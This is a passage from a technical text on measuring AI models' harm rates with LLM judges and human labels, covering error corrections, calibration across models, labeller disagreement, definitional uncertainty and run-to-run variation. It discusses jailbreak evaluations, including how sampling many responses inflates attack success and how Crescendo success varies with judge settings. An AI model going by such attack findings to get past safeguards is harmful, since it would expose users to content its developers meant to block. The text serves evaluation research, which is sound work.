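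Lee and colleagues similarly found that, on Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they checked was accurate enough for a Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

A small labelled sample can imply implausible error rates for the judge, which then distort the corrected harm rate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address this with constrained maximum likelihood. They use the human labels and a flat prior to calculate a 75% Bayesian interval for each of the judge's error rates, then find the most probable harm rate among solutions whose error rates fall inside those intervals. For example, if a judge wrongly flagged 8 of 400 harmless responses, its false alarm rate would be restricted to between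 about 1.4% and 3.1%.

An interval this narrow often excludes the true error rate. The constrained method accepts some bias in return for less variance, which helps most when labels are scarce. In a test on SafeRLHF, a collection of responses with human safety labels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged responses from Alpaca-7B. The constrained method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of its competitors, including PPI++. A version that divided responses into three groups by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately lowered it by more than 30% when labels were scarcest. Because these errors are squared, the two reductions correspond to drops of about 5% and 16% in the typical error.

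The method did much worse in a simulation of rare harm. The true rate was 1%, and a judge with 99% sensitivity and specificity labelled 10,000 responses. With 100 human labels, the average estimate was 1.8%, but the root-mean-square error was 7.7 points. Counting the harmful responses among those 100 would have given an error of 1.0 point. For the average to be so close to the truth despite such a large error, some runs must have been wrong by more than 20 points. Shen and colleagues warn that the model's parameters are hard to determine when the sample contains few harmful responses. At this rate, 37% of such samples would contain none, and the range allowed for sensitivity would then be 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true value of 99%.

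When the true rate was 2%, the error with 100 labels was 1.2 points, slightly smaller than the error from counting. A developer should therefore simulate this method at the harm rate it expects before relying on it.

As with Rogan-Gladen, errors in the assumed false alarm rate matter far more than errors in sensitivity when harm is rare.

### Testing a rate against a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the harm rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit L on the harm rate into a limit on the share of flags. At a 5% risk of passing a model that is actually at the limit, the model passes if the judge flags less than

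(1 − q0) + J·L − 1.645u

where u is the standard uncertainty of the flag rate and the judge's error rates combined, calculated at the limit. In the base example, a harm limit of 3% becomes a flag limit of 3.07%. The observed flag rate of 3.0% just passes.

For a harm limit of 1%, the flag limit is 1.4%. The judge's false alarm rate is 2.0%, so it would flag an average of 2.0% of a completely harmless model's responses, and the model would pass only about one time in ten. If people labelled 500 random responses instead, a model would pass with at most one harmful response, so a harmless model would always pass.

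Feng and colleagues found that all the practical methods had less power to pass acceptable models than an ideal test that knows the judge's error rates exactly. They call this difference the "Oracle Gap". PPI-based tests were more powerful than their own, but they accept the lower power because their method shows which of the judge's error rates is responsible for a poor result.

### One calibration set for two models

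Sharing a calibration set between two models requires fewer human labels but assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. Fiedler tested what happens when these error rates differ.

In the simulations, the second model was 5 points more accurate than the first, and the judge was equally good at recognising right and wrong answers. One set of runs varied J for the first model and kept J for the second 0.05 higher. Even at moderate values of J, intervals from the shared Rogan-Gladen correction contained the true difference too rarely, and their coverage worsened as J fell. Another set held the first model's J at 0.3 and increased the gap in J (Fiedler's ΔJ). By a gap of 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to the stated coverage. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided much of the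 bias but were far less precise.

Fiedler then used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used one third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the test. Accuracy corresponds to the harmless rate, so specificity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. The shared correction used only Qwen's calibration answers.

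The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models.

| | Biology | Maths | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J for Gemma / Qwen | 0.09 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.45 |
| **True difference** | **+4.8** | **+0.3** | **+2.6** | **+1.2** |
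| Raw | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | +2.5 (−1.4 to 6.4) | +9.3 (5.6 to 12.8) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −13.0 (−45.7 to 24.5) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +1.1 (−7.7 to 10.3) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |

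In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's raw rate with the judge's error rates on Qwen therefore lowered it from 69.9% to 24.4%, although Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%.

The raw difference already had the wrong sign, and a shared Rogan-Gladen correction enlarged it from −12.7 to −33.0. The correction divides the raw difference by J, so with a useful judge it can enlarge the difference but never reverse it. It can't help a developer decide which of two models is safer. It can help estimate how much safer, but only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. Fiedler tested four subjects with two judges, and in all eight cases the corrected difference was further from the truth than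 the raw one.

In biology, PPI++ recovered the right sign but estimated Gemma's lead at about three times its true size, and its interval excluded the true difference. The judge was so weak that PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled questions, so a chance difference between those questions and the test questions probably explains most of the error. In law, the raw difference between the models was accurate only by luck, because the judge overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points and the errors cancelled in the comparison.

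A much smaller mismatch would matter in a safety test. When researchers calibrate on model B and apply the result to model A, Fiedler's formula gives the average error as

[θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

where Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B, J is the value for B, and θ is the harm rate of A. Suppose specificity is 98% on the old model and 97% on the new one. With the other values from the base example, the new model's true harm rate of 1.14% would appear as about 2.26%. A one-point drop in specificity would double the reported rate.

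Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, and ΔJ for each pair, before trusting a correction. A ΔJ interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using the same correction for both models, but an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify doing so. In maths, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction led to a confident conclusion that two almost equal models differed.

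ΔJ adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity, so it can also hide a change in specificity, which matters most when harm rates are low. In engineering, the judge rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a clear difference. But it also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct answers, which offset part of the gap, and the ΔJ interval included zero. A developer should therefore report the difference in specificity separately, though small differences take many labels to detect. With 400 harmless labels per model, the difference between 98% and 97% has a standard uncertainty of 1.1 points. Reducing that uncertainty to half the difference would take nearly 2,000 labels per model.

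### A judge that flags nothing

If a judge flags nothing and its estimated specificity is 100%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero for any sensitivity above zero. The usual formula for the estimate's uncertainty also gives zero. The model would therefore appear perfectly safe whether the judge catches 90% of harmful responses or 5%.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a real agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. Its automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a judge flags nothing, its results can't put any limit on the true rate without human data.

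That conclusion holds when the judge's sensitivity is unknown. If independent evidence establishes a minimum sensitivity, the usual upper bound for a test with no flags still applies, but it can be loose. At a sensitivity of 5%, the bound for 1,000 responses is 6%. In the ordering system, the check caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be zero, and a lack of flags would then put no upper limit on the rate.

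In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model that served as judge did note a suspected bug in 125. But the system's programmers had not connected those notes, or the judge's quality scores, to the pass-or-fail check, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An audit of the judge's notes would have found a much higher sensitivity than an audit of the check, so researchers need to audit the exact label used to calculate the reported rate.

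PPI++ handles this case better. If the judge flags nothing in either the labelled or the unlabelled responses, p and p_c are both zero, and the estimate is the share of human-labelled responses that people marked as harmful. The judge's scores then add no information, but the estimate still includes any harm that people found.

### Raw or corrected?

The raw rate is easy to reproduce and adds no uncertainty from a calibration set. It can also be closer to the truth on average than the corrected rate if the judge's specificity is high enough. In the base example, where specificity is 98%, the root-mean-square error is 1.94 points for the raw rate and about 1.00 for the corrected rate. With a specificity of 99.5%, the errors would be 0.54 and 0.58 points, so correcting would be slightly worse. Judging more responses would favor correction, because it would reduce the random error in both rates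 but not the raw rate's bias.

In Fiedler's results with Mistral Large, the judge's errors did not cancel across models in biology, maths or engineering. This weakens another common defence of the raw rate, that errors cancel when the same judge scores every model. The choice between the raw and adjusted rate therefore depends mainly on which human labels a developer has.

| Human labels available | Defensible rate | Condition |
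|---|---|---|
| Random sample of this model's responses | PPI++ or the human labels alone | The sample contains enough harmful responses to estimate λ; otherwise use the labels alone |
| Separate set of harmful and harmless items | Rogan-Gladen | Evidence that the judge's error rates, above all its specificity, carry over to this model |
| Another model's responses only | Raw rate, with corrected rates for a range of plausible specificities | The developer states that nobody has checked the judge on this model |
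| None | Raw rate | The developer calls it a flag rate and makes no claim about the harm rate |

A developer tracking successive versions of one model might reasonably publish raw rates from a fixed judge, since consecutive versions often write alike. The ice-cube replies that lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score show how this can fail. When a new version starts giving a kind of reply its predecessor rarely gave, the judge's old error rates may no longer apply, and people need to label some of the new replies before anyone can interpret the change.

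## Labelling studies: when people disagree about what is harmful

All the corrections so far treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume either that people agree about every response or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. A rule such as a majority vote gives each response a single label, but a different rule or group of people might have given it another.

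### How far labels depend on the labellers

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to label the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Most labelling projects use three to five people per item. In each conversation, a person tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. A rater's overall label was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question.

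Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. On average, the other 104 rated just over 60% of conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about 6%.

In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Of all the conversations, 30% were judged unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd. The unsafe rate was therefore 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's.

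The team had aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts labelled exactly half of them unsafe, the full breakdown would be:

| | Crowd majority: unsafe | Crowd majority: not unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts: unsafe** | 20% | 30% |
| **Experts: safe** | 4% | 46% |

A judge that copied the experts perfectly would flag 50% of the conversations. Checked against the experts, it would have a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, and its rate would need no correction. Checked against the crowd, it would have a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 61%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula would lower its rate from 50% to 24%. Both rates are right for the labels used, because the correction converts the judge's standard into the labellers' standard.

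People disagree more about these conversations than about most test responses, so the gap in an ordinary test should be smaller. But if the harm rate is near 1%, a gap of one percentage point can double it.

### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. In the breakdown above it is 66%, but some of that would occur by chance. If the experts call 50% of conversations unsafe and the crowd calls 24% unsafe, with no connection between the two, they will still agree on 50% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

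κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.66 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.32.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of labellers. It also handles missing labels and graded scales, on which a 1 and a 5 can count as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. Alpha compares how often two labels of the same item differ with how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. It is one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second. Two ratings drawn at random from the DICES pool would differ about 52% of the time. If two raters of the same conversation differed 36% of the time, alpha would be 1 − 0.36/0.52, or about 0.3.

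These statistics are hard to interpret when nearly all the items share one label, as they do in most safety tests. In each row of this invented example, two people label 1,000 responses and agree on 98% of them.

| Both say harmful | Only one says harmful | Both say harmless | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 10 + 10 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10 + 10 | 970 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 10 + 10 | 980 | 98% | −0.01 |

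The people in the last row never agree that a response is harmful, which raw agreement hides and kappa reveals. But kappa also falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the labellers are just as good. Suppose two people each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.78 when half the responses are harmful and 0.30 when 1.14% are. A kappa from a sample enriched with harmful responses therefore can't show how well people would agree on an ordinary test, and a low kappa from an ordinary test doesn't prove that the labellers were careless.

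The choice of statistic can change which group looks most consistent. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most when measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. One possible reason is that a group that calls most conversations safe will have large majorities even if its members rarely agree on which ones are unsafe.

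A developer should publish the counts in the table as well as kappa, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them. At a low harm rate, the most useful statistic is probably the overlap among harmful labels. In the middle row, the two people agree on only 10 of the 30 responses that at least one of them called harmful, and the harm rate depends on those 30.

### Careless errors, unclear instructions and different values

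People make careless errors when they are tired or hurried. When the harm rate is low, these errors raise the measured rate, as a judge's false alarms do. Suppose the true harm rate is 1.14%, as in the base example, and each person mislabels 1% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. With one labeller per response, the average measured harm rate would be 2.12%. With a majority vote of three, it would be 1.17%, because two people rarely mislabel the same response.

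Careless errors also distort the judge's estimated error rates. In a randomly drawn calibration set with one such labeller, nearly half of the responses labelled harmful would be harmless. A judge with a true sensitivity of 90% would flag only about 49% of the responses labelled harmful. The Rogan-Gladen formula would then give a corrected rate of about 2.1%, which still includes the labellers' errors.

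Adding labellers solves this problem if their errors are independent. With 104 raters, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 conversations even if each rater mislabelled 30% of them. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the experts and the crowd in DICES. The experts' labels should also contain few careless errors, since a pool of five experts verified each one.

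Unclear instructions cause a different kind of disagreement. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes ambiguity, where the labeller lacks context, from vagueness, where the instruction uses a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is ambiguous if the labeller can't tell whether a nurse or a person in crisis is asking. The rule that made ice-cube replies count as "potentially harmful" is vague. More context would settle the first case and a tighter definition would settle the second, but adding labellers would not settle either.

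Labelling forms often hide this kind of doubt by making people choose one answer. Suppose that 60% of labellers think only "harmless" fits a response, 10% think only "harmful" fits, and 30% think either would be reasonable. If a third of that last group choose "harmful", the form records 20% harmful. It would record the same figure if everyone were certain and 20% thought the response harmful.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that forced choices can't distinguish these cases, even if nobody makes a careless error. The remedy is to let people select every label they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it. In the paper's simulations of choosing a judge, one label per item with such an option worked as well as three labels without it.

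Another of their simulations compared a single label per item with the decision the whole population of raters would have reached. The two differed on 30% of items. But the simulation drew each item's split of opinion at random, which makes contested items much more common than in a typical safety test.

How people give their labels can also affect which judge a laboratory chooses. In the published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Standard validation against forced-choice labels sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected when people could give several labels.

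Some disagreements come from people's values and persist even when everyone is careful and understands the question. Two people may agree on what a reply about safer drug use says, yet one thinks it prevents deaths and the other thinks it encourages drug use. Asking more people will show how common each view is, but not which one should determine the label. A detailed enough rule could make everyone give the same label, but only because whoever wrote it had already chosen between the views.

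A laboratory must also choose a cutoff to turn divided opinions into a yes-or-no label. Guerdan and colleagues describe this choice as a policy decision. The makers of Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity, labelled a comment toxic if at least half of its raters considered it toxic. If they had set the cutoff at 20%, they would have labelled more comments toxic from the same ratings.

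A laboratory can partly separate the three causes by experiment:

- If the same person gives the same response a different label a week later, the likely cause is carelessness or indecision.
- If people agree after the laboratory rewrites the instruction, the wording was probably at fault, although the new wording may also have imposed one side's values.
- If the same people remain consistently stricter than others under a clear instruction, they probably have different values.

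Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise in DICES. The experts who supplied the reference labels also define the raters' guidelines, so they may have applied the rules more accurately than the crowd. Alternatively, they may just have been stricter. Training the crowd on the experts' reasoning and repeating the labelling would help show which explanation is right.

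### An uncertainty that more data cannot reduce

Unclear instructions and different values both leave the measurand incompletely defined, which creates definitional uncertainty. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM) describes this as the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice for a given measurand. Changing the detail in the definition changes this minimum.

JCGM's entry on *true quantity value* explains that an incomplete definition is consistent with a set of true values, so there is a single true value only if the definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other uncertainties. The length of a steel bar measured to the nearest millimetre meets this condition, but a harm rate does not if reasonable people would define harm in ways that change the rate by a percentage point.

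Definitional uncertainty in attack tests often comes from responses that comply with a harmful request but contain wrong or unusable information. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted such responses as harmful. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether a model refuses, because the model did not refuse, and a more capable successor might give instructions that work. It also means the labellers don't have to test the content.

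Measuring how often a model provides real help with causing harm requires a narrower definition, which can give a much lower rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or practically useless instructions.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 responses comply with a harmful request, but only 10 contain information that would work. The harm rate is 3.0% if compliance counts and 1.0% if the content has to be usable. If the instructions ask only whether each response is "harmful", everyone might say yes to the 10 usable responses and 40% of people might say yes to each of the other 20. The average rate would then be 1.8% with one labeller per response, and 1.0% with the majority vote of a very large group. Adding labellers and taking a majority vote changes what the laboratory measures, because the vote discards the minority's view, while single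 labels include it in proportion.

One of two ways to deal with this in an uncertainty budget is to define each version of harm separately and report a rate for each, with its own budget. Similarly, when a quantity depends on a parameter such as time, JCGM takes the measurands to be the set of values that describe the dependence. Here the developer would report 3.0% for compliance and 1.0% for usable content. Each definition needs its own reference labels and its own estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because a judge that detects compliance well will raise many false alarms if only usable content counts.

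The other way is to report one rate and add a Type B term for the definition. The term can use a rectangular distribution from the narrow rate to the broad one, as with the kitchen scale's display. In the example, the midpoint is 2.0% and the standard uncertainty is 1.0/√3, or 0.58 percentage points. Even with a perfect judge and unlimited responses, the result would be 2.0 ± 1.2% with a coverage factor of 2.

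A laboratory that uses this term must avoid counting the same disagreement twice. If labellers applied different definitions, the statistical uncertainty of the labels may already include some of the resulting spread. JCGM allows a Type B term only for the part of an effect that the repeated observations don't already reflect.

A critic could object that the single rate hides a value judgement. Nobody in the example believes that the harm rate is 2.0%. That figure is halfway between the answers to two different questions, and giving them equal weight is a judgement about how much each question matters. The assumption that every rate in between is equally likely also fits the example badly, because only two definitions are under discussion.

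The reply is that any single rate involves such a choice, even one based on a majority vote or on the developer's own policy, and a Type B term at least makes the reported uncertainty larger when the definition matters. This defence is reasonable when the limits come from different readings of a vague instruction and a reader needs one number. It is weaker when people have different values, because the interval then presents a disagreement about what should count, as if it were doubt about a fact.

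Separate rates are also more informative for comparing models. Suppose a second model has a harm rate of 1.5% by the narrow definition and 5.0% by the broad one. It does worse than the first model by both definitions, so a reader can rank the two models without deciding which definition is right. With a Type B term, the results would be 2.0 ± 1.2% for the first model and 3.3 ± 2.0% for the second. These intervals overlap, so the ranking looks uncertain. Developers should therefore publish separate rates whenever they can state the competing definitions, and use the Type B term only when they can't.

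### Precise measurements of the wrong quantity

A completely clear definition can still be a poor one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A simple program could apply this rule without error, and enough responses would make the interval around the rate as narrow as anyone wanted. Social scientists would call this measurement reliable but not valid, because it gives consistent results but does not measure safety.

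They argue that this problem affects many published comparisons of attack success rates, because researchers seldom define success precisely. Without that definition, a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning, because its labels have no agreed standard to match. An audit can show that the judge agrees with a particular group of labellers, but not that either is measuring safety.

Two rates with the same name can also measure different quantities. In one paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The new attack got 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one for the judge to check, while the established attack got only one response. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a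 high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in that study had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

The prompts may not match the intended definition of harm either. That second study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from companies' usage policies. Without any attack, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. One prompt in the adult content category asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. The test counts answering it as a failure, though an answer probably breaks no company's policy.

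Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and answering the other seven was borderline. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

These counts show how large definitional uncertainty can be. If a model answers all ten prompts fully, its harm rate in this category is 10% when only the clear violation counts and 80% when the seven borderline prompts count too. Treating every rate in between as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of about 20 points. Labelling more responses to the same prompts or correcting for the judge's errors would not reduce this uncertainty. To reduce it, the developer would have to decide what the policy means for the borderline prompts, or replace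 them.

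## Controlled experiments: repeated runs and crossed designs

A laboratory can measure some sources of uncertainty directly by repeating a test and changing one part of it at a time. The simplest experiment is to send a model the same prompts again and count how often the verdict changes.

### The same prompts, run again

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. (A seed is the number that initializes the random draws.) Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

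A prompt flips if its label changes at least once across the runs. Across five runs at the same temperature, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increase, from 5.1% to 23.6%. Over all 20 runs, the average was 24.9%. Some of these flips were between refusal and partial compliance. With only two labels, the 20-run average falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Requests about copyright were the least stable, which is consistent with human labellers disagreeing most where the definition of harm is vague.

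Larsen also checked how often a single run matches the most common label across repeated runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common label of all 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. When compared with five runs at a fixed temperature, it matched on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the run being checked also counts toward the most common label.

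### Why flips partly cancel in the average

A harm rate depends only on the total number of harmful responses, so it can be accurate to a few tenths of a point even when the flip rate is 20%. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 prompts, 900 never elicit a harmful response and 100 do so 30% of the time. Two runs of this set give different verdicts on about 42 prompts. On average, 21 of those go from harmless to harmful and 21 go the other way. These changes mostly cancel, so the harm rate typically moves by about 0.65 points even though 4.2% of verdicts change.

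A prompt with a probability q of a harmful response gives different verdicts in two runs with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. If a share D of n prompts differs between two runs, the randomness of the output therefore gives the rate from one run a standard uncertainty of

√(D/2n)

For the invented set this is 0.46 points, the same as the within-prompt part calculated earlier.

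The formula also gives an upper limit on the effect in Larsen's data. For Llama at temperature 1, a prompt's most common label covered an average of 92.6% of its five runs. With five runs, D can then be at most twice the remaining 7.4%, or 14.8%. On 876 prompts, output randomness would add at most about 0.9 points of uncertainty to any yes-or-no rate from one run, even though 23.6% of the prompts flipped. The ordinary standard error already includes those 0.9 points, and is about 1.4 points for a model that fails to refuse 20.7% of the requests, as Llama did over all its runs.

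Flip rates are a poor entry for an uncertainty budget because they rise with the number of runs. A prompt that elicits harm 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. Agreement with the most common verdict is also a poor entry. In the invented set, the most common verdict is harmless for every prompt, so a majority vote over many runs would give a harm rate of 0% when the true rate is 3%. A developer who repeats prompts should average the labels instead of taking a vote.

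Flips cancel only if they are independent from one prompt to the next. A new model version or a different temperature can shift many prompts in the same direction, and adding prompts does not average out that shift. The shift also need not follow the flip rate. In Larsen's test, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, where flips were most common.

Cancellation also doesn't matter to a user who keeps trying until the model complies. The relevant measurand for that user is instead the chance of at least one harmful response in several attempts. Larsen found 454 prompt-model pairs with at least one fully compliant response, and for half of them the expected number of tries was two or fewer.

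### Temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

The same prompt can get different responses even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with how a server groups requests. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, which then changes the rest of the response.

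Larsen thinks this is probably why Llama gave identical text in all five runs at temperature 0 for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Most of the differences in text did not change the label. Qwen's text varied on more than 80% of prompts, but its label flipped on 9.2%.

Responses from commercial models vary too. In *The Great Pretender*, a paper on how randomness affects attack success rates, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. The prompts asked for things like the capital of France or a haiku, so the results show that the text varies but don't show how often a safety label would change.

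Repeats can also look more stable than they are. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) tested language models as judges of answer quality and found that the service handling the requests had returned saved copies for 99.8% of the repeats. The judges appeared perfectly consistent until the response IDs revealed the copies. A laboratory that finds no variation between runs should first check for saved copies.

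### Randomness in the judge

Some flips occur because the judge labels the same text differently on different runs. Larsen isolated these at temperature 0 by looking only at prompts with five identical responses. The Claude judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1, gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge gave mixed labels at the same 5.8% rate across all 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips, but the responses that varied may be harder or easier to label than the identical ones.

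Monteuuis and colleagues studied the judge's temperature in more detail. They ran four attacks on five open models and had two versions of Llama Guard check each successful response up to ten times. A response counted as a success only if the judge flagged it on every check. With the judge at temperature 0, ten checks gave the same success rate as one. At the study's standard settings, going from one check to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The largest effect was on the Crescendo attack, whose success rate with ten checks was 86% at judge temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

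The ten-check rule counts a response as harmful only if all ten checks flag it, so a response that the judge flags 90% of the time counts as harmful only 35% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that a single check overstates attack success therefore does not follow. Counting a response as harmful if any of the ten checks flagged it would have raised the rate. The average of single verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average flag rate, and only human labels could show whether that flag rate is too high.

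The size of the test also limits these results. The paper attributes some of the variation between seeds to its set of 10 prompts, where one changed result moves the rate by 10 percentage points, but an appendix calculates the confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts and five seeds. If there were 10 prompts, the formula should have used 50 results instead of 5,000, and the intervals should be about ten times as wide.

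Running the judge at temperature 0 is still sensible, since it removes most of one source of noise without extra work. It does not make the labels more accurate, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Letting a judge reason before it answers may add noise. In one experiment in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), an open Gemma model's verdicts varied more between identical calls when it had a thinking budget. The judge needs the same settings on the calibration set as on the test, so that the estimated sensitivity and specificity include the same randomness.

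### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every judge labels every item with every version of the instructions at every temperature, several times over. This shows how the labels change with a different judge or different instructions, which repeating a test with everything held constant cannot show. Because all the combinations are present, a statistician can separate the variation due to each factor from the variation due to combinations of factors.

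Combinations of factors matter as much as the individual factors. Suppose two judges each flag 6 of 100 responses. Their flag rates are both 6%, so neither is stricter overall. If they flag the same six, they agree completely, but if they flag no responses in common, they disagree on 12. Statisticians call a difference in overall strictness a main effect of the judge, and a disagreement about particular items an item-by-judge interaction.

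Generalizability theory uses these designs to estimate how much a score would change under different but equally acceptable conditions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends on which questions the examiners set and who grades the answers. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* describes the observed test as a sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions the tester could have used. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the variance component of each factor and interaction from a crossed experiment. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those components to predict the uncertainty of a test with a different number of items, judges or repeats.

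Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language models under the name Total Evaluation Error. The statistical model treats each label as a sum:

label = overall average + item + wording + temperature + judge + two-way interactions + leftover noise

The model is mixed because it contains both random and fixed factors. A factor is random if its levels are a sample from a larger set to which the result should apply, and fixed if the evaluator is interested only in those levels. Messing treats items and wordings as random. Judges and temperatures are fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately.

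With N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, the main terms of the predicted variance of the average are

σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × judge)/NM + σ²(wording × judge)/VM + σ²(item × wording)/NV + σ²(noise)/NVMR

Each variance component shrinks only when the test includes more of the factor it comes from. A test with a million items and one judge would still have the full variance due to that judge. The coverage of an ordinary confidence interval can therefore get worse as a test grows. In Messing's simulations with Chatbot Arena data, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they covered the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

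### A safety test with three judges

Messing's safety experiment used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered each prompt once, and Messing dropped three of the responses, leaving 141. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 labels, about 94% of which were "safe".

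The paper's April 2026 analysis divides up the variance of a single label, while the current version divides up the variance of the average over all the labels. Both contain a figure of 44% by coincidence, but it refers to a different source of variance in each.

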